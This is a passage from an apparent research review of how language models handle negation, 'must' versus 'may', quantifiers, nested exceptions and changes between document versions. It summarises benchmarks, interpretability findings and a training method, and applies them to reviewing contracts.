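share = (*g*(negated) − *g*(patched)) / (*g*(negated) − *g*(plain)).

Suppose *g* is 2 for the negated question and −6 for the plain one, a difference of 8. If a patch lowers *g* for the negated question to 0, it undoes 2/8, or 25%, of the effect.

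The main analysis used 1,540 pairs that Gemma 3 12B handled successfully. Patching the direct route from "not" to the last token undid only 1.3% of the effect. Most of the influence went through the words in between. Information from "not" first reached words that specify the kind of answer, such as "the capital of", where patching had its largest effect (15.1%) in layers 8 to 11. It then passed from these words to the last token, with a peak effect of 21.9% in layers 22 to 25. These figures come from separate experiments, so they don't add up to one complete circuit.

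At the last token, the negation changed the numbers in nearly the same direction whatever the question was about, with an average cosine of 0.85 between each change and the mean change. The model therefore seems to hold a general marker at this stage that the question is negated, and not yet a specific alternative such as "Paris". Yoon and colleagues call this marker the negation signal. When they subtracted it, Gemma went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases.

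The signal changes what later components do. Attention heads that normally help retrieve the original answer attend less to "Spain". In one of them, the share of attention on such words fell from 36.3% to 8.6%. Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which keeps the answer a city. A small group of neurons then raises the scores of particular candidate answers. Resetting five heads and 256 neurons to their values for the plain question undid 35% of the negation's effect, compared with 2% for heads and neurons chosen at random.

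The neurons tended to favour similar candidates even when the original answers differed. Gemma weakens "Madrid" and strengthens its usual substitute. It does not seem to rule out Madrid and then choose among the remaining cities. Its answer is acceptable as long as the weakening is strong enough and the substitute isn't the answer it should avoid.

The same changes occurred in failed cases but were smaller. In the head mentioned above, attention on "Spain" and similar words fell only from 38.1% to 17.2%. When the researchers artificially strengthened the changes in 606 failed cases, the share in which Gemma repeated its original answer fell from 100% to 57.6%.

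This account is better supported for Gemma than for other models. In a follow-up on factual questions, removing the negation signal restored the original answer in 57% of cases for Gemma 3 12B, but only 21% for Llama 3.1 and 11% for Qwen3.5. The link with confidence also remains unexplained. If models failed because they retrieved the original answer more strongly, the retrieval paths should have contributed more to that answer in failed cases than in successful ones, but they did not in any of the four models tested.

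Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, attribute more of the failure to a competing tendency in the models. They gave six open models prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" and compared each model's scores for a right and a wrong next word. The models preferred the right word in 92% to 97% of the plain prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. In 95% to 98% of pairs, the negation moved the model's preference in the right direction, but often not far enough for the model to prefer the right word.

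Zhou and colleagues then stopped attention heads in the later layers from fetching information from the rest of the prompt. Accuracy on negated prompts rose by 8 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. They picked the best layer for each model on the same prompts, so these gains are probably somewhat overstated. They conclude that late heads follow a shortcut, promoting words that commonly go with "amphibian", such as "frog", even when "not" comes before it. In the middle layers of Llama 3.1 and Mistral, they found signs that the model represents the negated idea itself. For "not a gas", for example, these layers promoted "solid".

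The two explanations overlap, since a correction that is too weak and a habit that is too strong produce the same wrong answer. They differ on how the model reaches the right answer. Zhou and colleagues think it mostly constructs the meaning of "not a gas", whereas Yoon and colleagues find that it suppresses one answer and promotes a favoured alternative. The prompts may explain some of this difference, because "not a gas" leaves only a few natural alternatives, while "not the capital of Spain" leaves thousands. In both studies, the models registered the negation internally even when they answered wrongly, so a wrong answer about a clause doesn't show that the model missed the word "not".

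### Training a model to correct itself more strongly

Yoon and colleagues used their diagnosis to design a training method called Adaptive Logit Inversion Training (ALiT). It amplifies the change that a negation already causes in the model, and the more confident the model was in its original answer, the more ALiT amplifies the change.

ALiT works on logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token. Suppose the model gives "Madrid" 10 and "Paris" 6 for the plain question, a lead of 4. For the negated question, it gives "Madrid" 8 and "Paris" 7. The negation has moved the scores by −2 and +1, but "Madrid" still ranks first. ALiT multiplies this movement by the smallest factor that puts another token ahead by the original lead of 4. That factor is 8/3, which gives "Madrid" about 4.7 and "Paris" about 8.7. Training then teaches the model to reproduce these scores for the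 negated question, with a penalty if its answers to plain questions change.

The researchers trained Gemma 3 12B on one of the factual benchmarks. On new questions from that benchmark, the share of answers that changed under negation rose from 58.1% to 96.6%. On the other five benchmarks it rose from 46.9% to 85.0%, and over 97% of the new answers were still of the right kind. The model's average score on four tests of general ability fell slightly, from 78.0% to 77.7%.

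Simpler methods had worse side effects. Rewarding the model for preferring another answer over the original one made it change nearly every answer, but about half of the new answers were of the wrong kind. Training it on specific alternatives taught it to repeat the same few answers. ALiT is still weak when the original answer is also the model's favourite. In those cases, the share of changed answers rose only from 34.2% to 40.2%.

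ALiT shows that training can fix much of the failure in this test, but not that a model trained this way reads prohibitions in documents any better.

### Tests with better results

Westhelle and Moreira (2026), in *NegNLI-BR*, tested recent open models on natural language inference in Brazilian Portuguese and found that many, including small ones, handle negation effectively. Their benchmark separates "important" negations, which change whether one statement follows from another, from "unimportant" ones, which don't. A model that merely reacts to the word "not" would treat both kinds alike. For example, "The tenant, who does not own a car, paid the rent" implies that the tenant paid the rent, with or without the "not". In "The tenant did not pay the rent", the "not" changes whether that conclusion follows.

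Westhelle and Moreira also measured how negations affect the models' internal representations. Important negations had a stable effect that differed from the effects of unimportant negations and neutral filler words. Training a raw model to be an assistant generally strengthened this effect.

Thunder-NUBench tests a finer distinction. The model sees a sentence and has to pick its logical negation from four options. This invented item shows the design:

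| Option | The warehouse, which stores paint, opened in 2019. |
|---|---|
| Standard negation (correct) | The warehouse, which stores paint, did not open in 2019. |
| Local negation | The warehouse, which does not store paint, opened in 2019. |
| Contradiction | The warehouse, which stores paint, opened in 2021. |
| Paraphrase | The warehouse, where the owner keeps paint, started operating in 2019. |

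Looking for "not" doesn't help a model choose between the first two options, because both contain it. They differ in scope, the part of the sentence that "not" applies to. Because language models asked to write a standard negation often negated a subordinate clause instead, So and colleagues wrote these two options by hand throughout the benchmark.

Larger models did well. With detailed instructions and no worked examples, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose correctly in 93.6% of cases and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 91.5%. Both are now well behind the best models. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly in only 51.4% of cases, and 71% of its errors were choices of a local negation. It had the most trouble with sentences that join two statements, such as "He submitted the report and attended the meeting", where it picked the version with only one part negated in 56% of cases. People who took the test did well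 on average, but some found it hard to tell the options apart.

That last error is partly a matter of definition. "He submitted the report and did not attend the meeting" contradicts the original, but it isn't the strict logical negation, which would also be true if he had attended without submitting anything. In a contract, though, local negations are often what matters. If "The supplier shall deliver and install the boiler" becomes "The supplier shall deliver and not install the boiler", a reviewer has to see that the duty to install has gone and the duty to deliver remains. A model that notices the "not" but misreads its scope would report the wrong change.

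### Why the results differ

Yoon and colleagues' questions require a model to produce an answer that isn't in the question. The words "capital of Spain" suggest Madrid, and the model has to reject that answer and find another. In natural language inference, the model is given both statements and only has to compare them. Asking whether a lease lets the tenant sublet is closer to the inference task, because the subletting clause contains the answer.

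Having the relevant text isn't enough by itself. Two of Yoon and colleagues' benchmarks are about invented people and places, so models could not answer from memory. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its answer in only 39% and 32% of these cases, compared with 55% on PopQA, a benchmark of real-world facts. In contracts, the strongly expected answer is the one that matches the usual wording. If such answers are hard to overturn there too, models would be most likely to go wrong on a "not" in a standard clause, such as "The insurer shall not pay the claim within thirty days".

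The questions are also unnatural. People hardly ever ask what is not the capital of Spain, and nearly every city in the world would be a correct answer. The screening instructions allowed questions that would be unusual in conversation. A model might reasonably take the "not" for a mistake and answer the question the person probably meant to ask. "The tenant may not sublet the flat" is an ordinary sentence, so the 37% to 71% failure rate probably overstates how often a model would misread it. Models do sometimes read prohibitions as permissions, though.

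It would still be a serious fault for a contract reviewer to treat an odd "not" as a slip. Edits that reverse a contract's meaning often look like slips, and a model that silently corrects one will describe the contract the parties probably intended instead of the one they are about to sign. Readers who passed over the missing "not" in the Wicked Bible may have made a similar correction in their heads.

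Model size explains some of the remaining difference. In Yoon and colleagues' test, the share of answers that changed when the question was negated rose from 39% to 47% to 63% across the three sizes of Gemma. On Thunder-NUBench, Qwen3's accuracy rose from 45% with 1.7 billion parameters to 76% with 32 billion. Most of the detailed work on mechanisms used models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, far smaller than those a law firm would normally use. But a more capable model isn't always better at handling negation. GPT-5.6 Luna answered more of the original questions correctly than any version of Gemma, yet it gave the same answer to the negated question more often than the largest Gemma did. Anyone choosing a model for contract review would need to test it on negation directly.

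Most of these tests also gave models little or no room to reason. Zhou and colleagues looked only at the next word, Vrabcová and colleagues allowed only "True" or "False", and So and colleagues asked for a single letter. Yoon and colleagues do not report whether GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 could reason before they answered. A model that first restates the question has another chance to take "not" into account, but it's unclear how much this would help without a comparison of the same model with and without reasoning.

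Changing the instructions can improve how accurately models handle negation. So and colleagues compared a one-sentence definition of the task with step-by-step guidance that told the model to find the main verb, negate it and leave the rest alone. The guidance raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 mini from 75.7% to 90.2% and that of GPT-4.1 from 88.1% to 93.6%, but slightly lowered that of Llama 3.1 8B. In *This is not a Disimprovement*, Barreto and Jana (2025) found that adding warnings or assigning the model a persona raised overall accuracy on negation by up to about 3 percentage points.

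For contract review, this suggests asking a capable model to list what each clause requires, permits and forbids before it answers questions. A lawyer can then check the list against the contract, and a dropped or misplaced "not" would be easier to spot in the list than in a yes-or-no answer.

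## Do models keep track of modal verbs, quantifiers and exceptions?

Many edits reverse a document's meaning by changing "must" to "may" or "all" to "some", or by deleting an exception, without using the word "not". In short test cases, recent models apply most rules with exceptions correctly, but they make more mistakes when one exception qualifies another. The evidence on modal verbs is harder to interpret because the main tests concern moral dilemmas and scientific claims, not contractual duties. There is little direct evidence on quantifiers such as "all" and "some".

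### The logic of duties, quantities and exceptions

Deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions, uses O for "obligatory" and P for "permitted". In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) explain how the two relate.

| Clause | Logical form | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The insurer must pay. | O(pay) | The insurer has a duty to pay. |
| The insurer may pay. | P(pay) | The contract allows payment. |
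| The insurer must not pay. | O(not pay), equivalent to not P(pay) | The contract forbids payment. |
| The insurer need not pay. | not O(pay), equivalent to P(not pay) | The insurer can refuse. |

The last two clauses differ in the scope of "not", which applies to paying in "must not pay" and to the duty in "need not pay". An insurer that is forbidden to pay has no duty to pay, but an insurer with no duty to pay may still be allowed to.

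"Must" implies "may" in this logic, because a consistent set of rules allows whatever it requires. So if an edit changes "must pay" to "may pay", the new clause follows from the old one, even though the policyholder has lost the right to payment. A checker will miss the edit unless it also tests whether the old clause follows from the new one, as two-way NLI does.

Likewise, "all" implies "some" if the group has any members, but not the other way round. "Some" can mean either "some and possibly all" or "some but not all", according to *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025).

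Moving a "not" can change a sentence's meaning less visibly. "The policy covers drivers who have not had an accident" promises cover to accident-free drivers. "The policy does not cover drivers who have had an accident" excludes drivers who have had one but doesn't promise cover to anyone.

"Except" and "unless" take cases out of a general rule, and a second exception can put some of them back. An invented insurance clause reads, "The insurer must cover all drivers in the household except those under 21, unless they have passed an advanced driving test." Three drivers live in the household. Ana is 45, Ben is 19 and hasn't taken the test, and Cara is 20 and has passed it.

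| Version of the clause | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| "Must" becomes "may" | Insurer's choice | Not covered | Insurer's choice |
| "All" becomes "some" | Uncertain | Not covered | Uncertain |
| "Unless they have passed an advanced driving test" deleted | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Everything from "except" onwards deleted | Covered | Covered | Covered |

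In the "some" version, the insurer has to cover at least one of Ana and Cara but can choose which, so neither can rely on the clause alone.

"Notwithstanding" gives one clause priority over another. Suppose clause 9 of an insurance policy excludes anyone with a drink-driving conviction, and Ana has one. If the cover clause begins "Notwithstanding clause 9", it overrides the exclusion and Ana keeps her cover. Changing the opening to "Subject to clause 9" gives the exclusion priority, so she loses it.

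### Can models tell "must" from "may"?

Ozeki and colleagues tested five models, all now old, directly on the basic inferences, using 640 short problems built from eleven patterns. The best model, GPT-4o, answered 84% correctly without examples and 97% when the prompt contained one worked example of each pattern.

Most of the models did worse on the step from "must" to "may". In one case, GPT-4o rejected the inference from "people must look after their health" to "people can choose to" do so. Ozeki and colleagues count this as an error, but a contract reviewer would be right to reject the inference, because "may" in a contract normally gives someone a choice.

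The models also tended to accept that "You must tell the truth" implies "You must tell the truth or lie". Standard deontic logic allows this inference, but most people would reject it, and Ozeki and colleagues mark it wrong. The same mistake could matter in a contract, where changing "The insurer must pay the claim" to "The insurer must pay the claim or reject it" removes the duty to pay. Anyone who asks a model whether two clauses are equivalent should tell it to compare what each party can demand or refuse.

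Models of that period also relied heavily on keywords. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that words of obligation made models more likely to classify a sentence as a duty in every case tested. This tendency helps with "The insurer must pay" but can mislead a model on "The driver must have been tired", which contains no duty.

### An audit of "should" and "should not"

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *When Prohibitions Become Permissions*, tested 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas. In one, a repairman can't afford surgery that might save his daughter from permanent disability, and he could easily rob a store. The models had to agree or disagree with four statements about each dilemma. Two were simple ("should" and "should not"), and two were more complicated.

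Elkins and Chun converted each answer into support for the action. Agreeing that the man should rob the store counts as support, and so does disagreeing that he should not. If a model agrees with "should" 60% of the time, it ought to agree with "should not" 40% of the time, which gives 60% support under both wordings. The Negation Sensitivity Index (NSI) measures departures from this pattern:

NSI = highest rate of support − lowest rate of support,

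taken across the four statements. A score of 0 means that the wording made no difference, and 1 means that support swung from never to always.

The table gives average support over all the dilemmas, with the robbery as the example.

| Statement | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|
| He should rob the store. | 24% | 25% | 37% |
| He should not rob the store. | 77% | 34% | 21% |
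| He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store. | 31% | 32% | 39% |
| He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store. | 100% | 57% | 44% |

The four open models were small, with about 1 to 4 billion parameters, and had NSI scores of 0.71 to 0.89. Among the commercial models, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.00, GPT-5.1 0.20, Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.44 and Claude Haiku 4.5 0.71. Newer models have since replaced most of these.

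Elkins and Chun's figures don't establish their conclusion that the open models endorse prohibited actions 77% of the time. The models supported the "should" statement 24% of the time, so they disagreed with it 76% of the time, and they disagreed with the "should not" statement 77% of the time. They may have ignored the "not", or they may have tended to disagree with whatever they read.

A third explanation is that a model can consistently reject both "He should" and "He should not" if it treats the action as permissible but not obligatory. The NSI counts this as a contradiction because it scores rejecting a prohibition as support for the action. The dilemmas were designed to have no obvious right answer, so this middle position is natural. The fourth statement has a similar problem, since rejecting it could reflect concern for the daughter without implying approval of robbery.

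By Elkins and Chun's own index, a model that handles negation correctly should show no change. The US models changed less (from 25% to 34%) than the Chinese models (from 37% to 21%), yet they describe the Chinese models' drop as movement in the correct direction.

The audit measures whether models' moral judgments are stable. It doesn't test whether they understand what a document says, so a model could read "The tenant shall not sublet" correctly and still give inconsistent answers about robbery. The most useful result for contract review may be that the version of Grok 4.1 without reasoning had an NSI of 0.48, while the version with reasoning had 0.23. This supports the idea that reasoning before answering helps with negation, though it is only one pair of models.

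### When "may" expresses doubt

"May" can also express uncertainty, as in "The leak may have caused the damage". If a model summarises this as "The leak caused the damage", the change could affect the outcome of an insurance claim. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models make such changes when they rewrite a text.

Five models each paraphrased 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 from radiology reports. They also rewrote the scientific sentences as newspaper reports and the medical ones in plain language for patients. GPT-5.4 mini then judged which version of each sentence expressed more certainty, without being told which was the original. It compared each pair twice, in opposite orders. The table gives the share of rewrites that raised or lowered the certainty.

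| Model | Science, paraphrase | Science, news style | Radiology, paraphrase | Radiology, plain language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.5% | 44.3% | 25.8% | 12.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1% | 74.8% | 29.1% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2% | 75.3% | 24.3% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1% | 57.7% | 31.1% | 18.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 69.3% | 38.3% | 26.0% |

Most of the models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them, typically 1.5 to 2 times as often. Repeated paraphrasing made this worse for the radiology sentences. Claude Haiku 4.5 had strengthened 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five.

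Larger models had the same problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty of 56% of the scientific sentences when writing in news style and 27% of the radiology sentences when paraphrasing. For GPT-5.4, the figures were 46% and 19%. Telling the models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the same certainty lowered the average rate for scientific paraphrases from 51% to 40%. With these instructions, the models strengthened and weakened claims about equally often.

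These rates include slight changes, and people often disagree about how certain a sentence sounds. In a check with 129 people, the judge's ratings matched the group's average better than a typical person's did (correlations of 0.47 and 0.34), but neither match was close. Belem and colleagues did not test legal text, and models could treat "may" differently when it means permission rather than doubt.

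The results are still a reason for caution when reviewing a contract through a model's summary. A model that lists each party's duties might make a duty sound stronger or weaker than it is in the contract. It would be safer to have the model quote the exact modal verb and any exceptions next to each duty.

### Little evidence on quantifiers

Ozeki and colleagues included rules about "all" members of a group, such as "All first-year students are required to submit assignments". GPT-4o answered 78% of the problems correctly in this part of the test without examples and 92% with them. But these problems also included "if" rules, and the hardest patterns involved negation, so the scores are weak evidence of how well the model handles the word "all" itself.

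In LEXFLIP, replacing "all" with "some" lowered similarity scores less than deleting "not" did, but similarity scores don't measure whether a model understands the new rule. Thunder-NUBench tests the scope of "not", but not how changing it affects anyone's rights. A better test would be to give a model the household clause with "some" in place of "all" and ask it whether Cara can insist on cover.

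### Rules with several layers of exceptions

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Statute to Control Flow*, tested whether models can work out which part of a rule overrides which. They collected 2,290 provisions from Chinese and US law, the EU's data protection regulation and company policies, and represented each as a tree of rules and exceptions. The general rule has to state explicitly that it doesn't apply where an exception does. In this form, the household clause becomes:

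duty to cover = in the household AND NOT (under 21 AND NOT passed the test)

The models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were good at finding the words of an exception but often attached it to the wrong part of the rule. In the household clause, a model might attach "unless they have passed an advanced driving test" to the main duty instead of the age limit. A driver who passed the test would then lose cover. The models did worse as exceptions were nested more deeply, even among provisions of similar length, so length alone doesn't explain the errors.

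Making models write out the tree first helped mainly where an exception decided the outcome. On other cases the results were mixed.

*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested whether models reach the right decision under such rules. Its 225 scenarios cover two UK immigration requirements, an invented law on certifying spacecraft, and an invented construction insurance policy modelled on real London market clauses. The hardest rules have the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B".

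In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of the 68 spacecraft cases correctly and wrongly rejected the other seven. It got all seven wrong again in each of ten further attempts, so the errors weren't random. When prompted to check each exemption separately, the model wrongly rejected only four cases but wrongly approved 20, and its accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

When Simpson and colleagues repeated the test in April, the error rate had dropped from 10% to 1.5%, although the model's name and version number hadn't changed. On the insurance policy, GPT-5.4 went from 96.6% to 100%. These changes were improvements, but a law firm that tests a model once can't assume the result will hold a month later.

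Simpson and colleagues work for Aethis, which develops a competing system in which a language model translates rules into formal logic and a separate program applies them. This gives them an interest in showing that language models are unreliable on their own. But judging by their own data, the best models now make few mistakes on short, self-contained rules.

Longer rules are harder for models. *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 problems on US tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law, each with the relevant rules and the facts of a case. On a set of 35 especially hard tax calculations, the best model, OpenAI's o3, got 44.4% right. On 78 hard yes-or-no housing questions, the best average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no" was 46.8 out of 100.

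Dou and colleagues chose these problems for their difficulty, so the scores don't show how models perform on ordinary cases. The samples are also small, and the tax result is uncertain by about 16 points either way. Among housing questions that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt, more than 93% of errors came from applying the wrong rule. In the tax calculations, models more often got the facts of the case wrong. The benchmark does not change single words, so it doesn't test whether a model would notice a missing "unless".

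Letting a model search the rules can help. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) put the law in a separate file and gave models tools to look up passages and run calculations. On the hard tax problems, accuracy rose from 30% to 60% for GPT-5.2 and from 36% to 54% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but fell from 34% to 11% for the smaller Qwen3.5-35B. GPT-5.2 ran with its reasoning turned off, so it might normally do better.

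### Expectations about standard clauses

Models can also rely on what a contract would normally say. In *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), models had to predict a hidden clause from the rest of an agreement. Accuracy fell to about 60% when the agreement was reversed or when the hidden clause departed from the usual legal or market rule. For one very familiar kind of agreement, the models were just as accurate without seeing any of its text.

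This task differs from reading a reversed clause because the models couldn't see the words they had to predict, but it shows how strongly their predictions favour standard terms. People with legal training also tended to favour the standard term over the one in front of them. Edits to familiar clauses may therefore be the easiest to miss, as the negation results also suggested.

### The wording of the question

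A model's answer about a clause can also change when only the question changes. This matters in court as well as in contract review, since a US federal judge has asked chatbots about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance dispute.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 insurance scenarios, each with a policy term and a loss that the term might or might not cover. They asked about each scenario in nine ways, such as "is John covered", "is John not covered" and "do you agree" with a statement that he is. Adjusted for the wording, all nine answers agreed in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, whereas a consistent model's answers would agree every time.

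The wording of a question can have a large effect on a model's answer. The instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B concluded that the policyholder had cover in 43% of scenarios when asked a plain yes-or-no question, 1% when asked whether it agreed that the person had cover, and 47% when asked whether it agreed with the opposite statement.

The test is demanding, partly because some questions, such as whether the model disagrees that someone is not covered, confuse people too. But the conclusions were unanimous for only 33% of items even without the four wordings that most often produced a minority answer. Many scenarios were also borderline, whereas a clear change from "must" to "may" should leave less room for doubt.

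Most of the models were old or had little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. Purushothama and colleagues cite later work by Petersen and colleagues, who found that GPT-5 with reasoning was relatively robust to changes in wording, but its answers still didn't match human judgments well.

These results suggest using a model to check whether a clause has changed by asking it the same pair of opposite questions about both versions, such as "Does this clause oblige the insurer to pay?" and "Does this clause leave the insurer free to refuse?" The answers should be yes and no for the version with "must", and no and yes for the version with "may". If the model answers yes to both questions about the same version, a person needs to read the clause.

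Repeating a single question would be a weaker check, because three of the 15 models gave the same answer to the plain yes-or-no question in all 138 scenarios. Their answers would look stable even if someone had altered the policy.

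## Can a model find the change when it has a trusted text to compare with?

An ordinary diff finds every change if the reviewer has an unaltered earlier version of the document. Diffs are of little use when the two texts differ in wording, order or language, or when the trusted text is another kind of document, such as the term sheet that a contract is supposed to follow. Language models do better in these cases, but they still miss many changes, and miss deleted content much more often than added content.

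### What a diff can and cannot do

A diff program lines up the parts that two texts share and reports the rest. Python's standard diff tool, difflib, finds the longest stretch that both versions contain, then repeats the search in the text before and after it. If somebody changes "must" to "may" in a sixty-page policy, the program matches everything on either side of that word and reports one replacement.

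The program doesn't identify which changes affect meaning, so a person or a model still has to sort them. This should be much easier for a model than searching two long documents, because it can examine one pair of short passages at a time, and capable models usually interpret short clauses correctly.

Some edits also change the meaning of clauses whose wording stays the same. Suppose the definitions section of a policy changes "'Driver' means a person aged 17 or over" to "aged 25 or over". The diff shows that line, but it doesn't show that the duty to cover "all drivers in the household", twenty pages later, now applies to fewer people. A reviewer needs the whole document as well as the list of changes.

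Diffs work badly when someone has moved or reworded the text. A typical diff program shows a moved clause as a deletion in one place and an insertion in another, so it doesn't single out a word changed during the move. If someone has reworded every sentence, the diff marks nearly everything.

Reordering makes the comparison harder for language models too. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, explain why by counting comparisons. If two copies of a 100-clause contract are in the same order, a checker can compare each clause with its counterpart, which takes 100 comparisons. If the order differs, any clause in one copy could match any clause in the other, which gives 10,000 possible pairs. Doubling the contract's length doubles the number of comparisons when the order is the same, but quadruples the number of possible pairs when it differs.

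Singhal and colleagues tested whether models follow this pattern by training a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, separately on each of 22 tasks. In twelve tasks, such as finding text missing from a copy that keeps the original order, the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the input's length. The average score on these tasks fell from 0.91 to 0.79 as the input grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens. In the other ten, which include the same search with both copies shuffled, the number of comparisons grows faster than the length, and the average score fell from 0.85 to 0.51.

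Some systems save computing power by processing each passage separately before answering a question about all of them. Processing passages separately made almost no difference on the twelve simpler tasks but lowered the average score on the other ten by 66% at 32,000 tokens. A review tool built this way could therefore pass a simple comparison test and still do badly on a reorganised contract.

Ordinary software can match identically worded clauses in any order, so the difficult ones are those that someone has both moved and reworded. Matching these by heading or subject before comparing each pair would avoid most of the extra work.

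### Reworded laws

*Fine-Grained Semantic Comparison of Legal Documents using LLMs* (Rykov, Ivanov and colleagues, 2026) tests how much better models do than a diff when the wording changes. Its benchmark, LegDiff, has 154 pairs of paragraphs from nine Russian legal codes, each pair showing a provision before and after a real amendment. Two annotators marked the passages that contradict each other and those that add something new, and a program paired up the remaining text as equivalent. This gave 85 contradictions, 111 additions and 262 equivalent passages. For a harder version, Claude Opus 4.6 reworded the equivalent passages, and people checked the results.

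A model has to divide both paragraphs into spans, match them up and label each pair. For comparison, Rykov and colleagues ran difflib, counting replaced text as a contradiction and inserted or deleted text as an addition. The table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Method | Contradictions, original wording | Contradictions, reworded | Additions, original wording | Additions, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
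| Diff | 40.2 | 7.6 | 60.2 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained for the task | 22.1 | 10.1 | 54.7 | 50.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.8 | 23.2 | 68.2 | 70.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 44.4 | 29.8 | 70.5 | 72.5 |

(The paper's overall averages for GPT-5.2 don't equal the mean of its scores for the three labels, so the separate scores are a safer guide.)

When the unchanged passages kept their original wording, GPT-5.2 beat the diff on contradictions by only four points, which is too little to mean much with 85 items. In a smaller English test of 44 paragraph pairs, the diff scored slightly higher, 43.6 to 41.2. When the unchanged passages were reworded, the diff reported harmless rephrasings as contradictions and its score collapsed, while GPT-5.2 kept about two thirds of its score. The model's advantage therefore comes mainly from its ability to ignore rewording. No method did well on contradictions, the category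 that includes reversals.

GPT-5.2's score of 29.8 may understate how many contradictions it found, because the scoring is strict about where a span begins and ends. A predicted pair counts only if each span has a token Jaccard overlap of at least 0.8 with the annotators' span, and the annotators marked the shortest span they could. Suppose they marked "must" and "may", and the model answered "must pay" and "may pay". The overlap is 1/2, so the scorer records both a missed contradiction and a false one, although the answer would show a lawyer where the contradiction is. Even when the marked span is three words long, one extra word lowers the overlap to 3/4, which is still below the threshold.

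When Rykov and colleagues lowered the required overlap from 0.8 to 0.25, GPT-5.2's score on the reworded text rose from 29.8 to 51.1 for contradictions and from 52.7 to 93.1 for equivalent passages. Much of the apparent failure was therefore disagreement about where passages begin and end, but the model still made many real errors on contradictions, scoring 51.1 even under this lenient rule. The task is also hard for people, as the two annotators agreed on 71.2% of their decisions before they settled their differences.

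The diff is also far more useful than its score suggests to someone who wants to read every change. A diff finds every changed character by design, yet it scored only 40.2 on contradictions with the original wording, because its spans and labels often didn't match the annotators'. For example, if an amendment deletes "not" from a ban, the diff reports a deletion, but this test counts the change as an addition.

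Training on artificial edits helped much more with equivalent passages than with contradictions. Rykov and colleagues made 907 training pairs by having a model alter passages from other Russian codes. After training on them, Qwen2.5 32B improved from 46.4 to 64.6 on reworded equivalent passages, but its score on contradictions fell from 10.6 to 10.1. The smaller Qwen2.5 7B improved only from 3.0 to 7.6 on reworded contradictions. On contradictions that kept the original wording, Qwen2.5 7B rose from 4.6 to 14.5 and Llama 3.1 8B from 5.5 to 10.7, both far below the diff's 40.2.

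### Versions in two languages

A diff can't compare a contract with its translation, because nearly every word differs. *SwissGov-RSD* (Wastl, Vamvas and Sennrich, 2025) tested other methods on 224 Swiss government web pages, each in English, German, French and Italian. The versions are supposed to match but sometimes don't. For example, one German page has a paragraph about emergency calls that the English page lacks. Annotators compared the English text with each of the others and rated from 0 to 5 how much each word or phrase differed in meaning.

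Wastl and colleagues scored each method by its Spearman correlation with these ratings, which measures how well two rankings agree, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. GPT-4o mini, trained for the task, scored 78 to 82 on an earlier benchmark made from short sentences and machine translations, but only 1 to 5 on the real web pages. Two annotators who rated the same pages agreed at 44 to 65, depending on the language, so the task is difficult but clearly possible.

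Token embeddings gave the best results on the real pages, between 12 and 26. This method matches tokens as BERTScore does and counts low similarity as a difference. It can detect a missing paragraph, but it would probably give a low difference score to a "must" that the translator had changed to "may", since the two words have similar embeddings.

These results are weak evidence of what current models can do. The largest models tested on the web pages were GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, which are both now old. They had to output a number for every word in texts that averaged about 400 words, and GPT-4o returned too many or too few numbers for 2.1% of the texts. A lawyer would instead ask for a list of discrepancies, which is a more natural task for a language model.

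### Why missing text is harder to notice

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models an original text and a copy with about 10% of its lines deleted, and asked them to list the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to program code. A simple program could do this task perfectly, but the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71.2 out of 100, and no model scored above 40.0 on code.

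The models were much better at finding inserted lines than deleted ones. The three models tested on insertions scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. But the inserted lines came from *Harry Potter*, and a reader could spot those in a poem or a program without looking at the original, so the comparison exaggerates how much easier insertions are to find.

Fu and colleagues suggest that the difficulty comes from how attention carries information between tokens. Each token has a set of numbers called a key. To process a new token, the model compares it with the keys of earlier tokens and takes more information from those that match well. An inserted line adds tokens, and therefore keys, to the altered copy, but a deleted line leaves nothing there to mark the gap. To find the deletion, the model has to start from the line in the original and establish that nothing in the copy corresponds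 to it.

To test this explanation, the researchers put a marker in the copy wherever a line was missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9 to 83.3, and its score on code from 35.7 to 64.9. The improvement fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also showed how many lines were missing and where. The model still made many mistakes on code with every gap marked, so the lack of anything to attend to can't be the only problem.

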